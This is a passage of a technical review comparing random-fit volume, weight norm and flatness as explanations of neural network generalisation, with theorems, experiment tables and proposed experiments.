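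In one case, random fitting and weight decay learn the same functions at the same rate. Madhow and Wang derive a squared error of order $N^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ for random exact fits to noiseless labels, using networks of fixed width whose depth grows with N. Their result covers functions with a finite two-layer cost (with the incoming weights measured slightly differently). Parhi and Nowak proved the same rate for two-layer networks with weight decay and noisy labels.

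### Wide and deep matrix factorisations

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the volume hypothesis fails for wide matrix factorisations but holds for deep ones. They drew the factors at random until the product matched the measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix.

As the factors become wider at a fixed depth, the entries of their product become independent and Gaussian. The measurements then give no information about the rest of the matrix, and guess-and-check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers linear and tanh units but not ReLUs. With Gaussian weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

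With many layers, the largest singular value of a product of random weight matrices dominates the others, so almost every guess is close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, a guess that fits the measurements is usually close to it. The probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. This theorem assumes linear units, suitable measurements and a product rescaled to norm 1. In experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements, gradient descent from small weights did well at every width with linear and tanh units, while guessing fell to chance level.

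In these wide factorisations, explanations based on volume and on norm predict different results. The density of a Gaussian distribution with equal variances depends only on the sum of squared weights, so the exact fit with the highest density is the one with the smallest norm. With two layers, this fit also has the smallest nuclear norm, and it recovers a low-rank matrix if there are enough suitable measurements. A typical draw from the exact fits has a far larger norm and does not recover the matrix. Gradient descent does recover it, as the norm-based view predicts.

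### What happens with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments unfavourable to the hypothesis used very few examples, while Yang and colleagues had found support for it with much larger training sets. They studied training set sizes between these, using ten classes and networks whose weights are all 1 or −1.

Guessing does not work at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting rare states. It changes a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited less often. It calculates how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to visit them all equally often. Some runs took over 600 hours. For the smallest network, the table compares the most common test accuracy (%) among exact fits with the average test accuracy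 under gradient descent.

| Training examples | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, random fit | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random fits generally shrank as data grew, though for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the random fits in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On FashionMNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so random fits caught up in relative terms on only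 one of the two data sets.

Every squared weight here is 1, so all networks of the same architecture have the same norm. The norm alone therefore cannot explain gradient descent's advantage, but the margin at that norm still might.

### Norm and volume in one formula

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the size of the region of weight space around a trained network where networks behave almost like it. For a language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance that random starting weights fall in this region at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Overfitted networks occupied smaller regions.

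They interpret these volumes as description lengths. If the starting weights are Gaussian with variance s², then describing a region of volume V takes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\text{average of }\|\theta\|^2}{2s^2}-\ln V .$$

Small weights and a large volume both shorten the description, so on this account the norm and the volume are two parts of the same measure of complexity. Weight decay acts directly only on the norm.

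However, a large volume does not always indicate good generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) trained one network on all 60,000 MNIST images and others on smaller fractions. The network trained on all the images was also a minimum of the loss on 1 per cent of them, but training on that 1 per cent never reached such a solution. The proposed reason is that poor solutions take up far more volume when data are scarce, and more data remove them.

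### Large steps limit bending

Near a minimum with curvature c in some direction, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what this means for the function that a two-layer ReLU network with one input computes. Suppose the network fits every example exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error. The sharpness is then at least the squared length of the output's average gradient with respect to the weights. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. Take a hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v that is active on a share p of the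 training inputs. Let m be the average of these inputs and a their average distance from the unit's kink. The unit contributes

$$p^2v^2(1+m^2)+p^2u^2a^2\;\ge\;2\,|v|\,|u|\,g,\qquad g=p^2a\sqrt{1+m^2},$$

by the same inequality of arithmetic and geometric means that turns weight decay into a penalty on products. Since the total cannot exceed 2/η, the function must satisfy

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 ,$$

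where g(x) is the smaller of the values for units active to the left and to the right of x.

Large steps therefore limit the same bending that weight decay penalises, but they limit it more strictly in the middle of the data. If many training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the slope changes can total at most about 68 if they are all at 0, and about 7,000 if they are all at 0.8. Large steps don't limit bending outside the range of the data. Weight decay with penalised biases, by contrast, penalises kinks more when they are far from zero. The stability condition only sets an upper limit, so it does not favour one exact fit over another if both are below that limit.

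Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with many inputs and found that it correctly predicted the effect of the step size on MNIST. They also constructed a function that two-layer networks cannot approximate at stable minima with any fixed step size, but that a three-layer network can compute at a stable minimum. Similarly, the weight penalty for the pyramid is infinite at two layers and finite at three.

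*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) gives another connection between flatness and smoothness. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change in the input acts like a small change in the first-layer weights. Therefore, at a flat minimum, the output cannot change sharply with the input.

### The shape of the data decides whether flatness helps

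With inputs on a sphere, a single crease can cut off any one point from all the others. A hidden unit can then respond to one training example only, so p is 1/N and the stability condition barely limits the unit. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* proves that at most N such units can fit any labels, even random ones, with a sharpness of at most

$$1+\frac{D^2+2}{N},$$

where D is the largest absolute label. For 1,000 labels of 1 or −1, this is 1.003, so the network is flat enough for almost any step size below 2.

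Weight decay would penalise this network heavily. On a sphere of radius 1, a unit whose crease lies between the centre and its training point needs a product |v|‖u‖ of at least 1 to output 1 or −1. With 1,000 such units, the penalty is at least 1,000.

Flatness helps generalisation when the inputs lie on a few low-dimensional pieces. If these are m-dimensional balls, the gap between test and training error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/(2m+4)}$, where N is the number of training examples, however many coordinates the inputs have. Even for line segments (m = 1), cutting this bound to a tenth takes a million times as many examples.

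The same paper compares the two cases by training networks of 1,000 hidden units on noisy labels with 50 inputs. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the mean squared distance from the noise-free labels ended at 1.02, about the variance of the noise, so the network had memorised the noise. When they lay on a union of 20 lines, the distance was 0.07. Most hidden units responded to less than a tenth of the data on the sphere, whereas many responded to between 10 and 40 per cent on the lines. Networks trained on MNIST images also went far longer without fitting the noise than networks trained on Gaussian inputs.

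### Measuring sharpness and complexity together

Rescaling a ReLU unit can change sharpness, as it can the weight norm, without changing the function the network computes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, reduced this problem by measuring changes to each weight relative to its size. They tested all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures on trained image networks.

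They compare pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity. That network should have the smaller gap between test and training loss, and the pair counts as a contradiction if its gap is larger. Random measures would give contradictions in about 50 per cent of pairs. The table gives the percentages for one kind of sharpness, measured using either tiny changes to the weights or random changes about half the size of the weights.

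| Networks | Tiny changes, weight norm | Large changes, weight norm | Large changes, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 31.3 |

The function norm measures the size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score. Unlike the weight norm, it depends only on the function the network computes, and it remains reliable in comparisons across architectures. Path norms and products of spectral norms were less consistent. No pair worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures or additional factors would explain it.

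The results are much better than those of Jiang and colleagues, who combined sharpness and norm into one number. But the function norm may have done well partly because the results use test loss rather than test error, and larger scores raise the loss on confident mistakes. The weight norm's good result for the normalised ResNet-18 may likewise reflect the learning rate and decay strength, which largely set the norm of normalised weights.

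### Experiments that could separate the accounts

An experiment with noisy data on a sphere could separate the effects of flatness and norm on generalisation. Flatness does not prevent networks from memorising such data, while norm-based bounds hold for any inputs of bounded length. One could train two-layer networks with small steps and weight decay, and compare them with networks trained without weight decay and stopped at the same training error. If the networks with weight decay came closer to the noise-free function without being flatter, their smaller norm would be a better explanation than flatness.

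Separating volume from norm requires random fits and trained networks with equal margins relative to their norms. The counting method of Pakman and colleagues could provide them if it also recorded the smallest margin on the training set, since all their networks of one architecture have the same norm. If gradient descent lost its advantage at equal margins, the margin relative to the norm would explain that advantage. If the advantage remained, neither volume nor norm would be enough to explain it. Peleg and Hein's results hint at the second outcome. After a single pass through the data, their SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, yet still predicted better at equal loss. However, Peleg and Hein normalised by the steepest slope of the function instead of the weight norm, and used only 16 training images.
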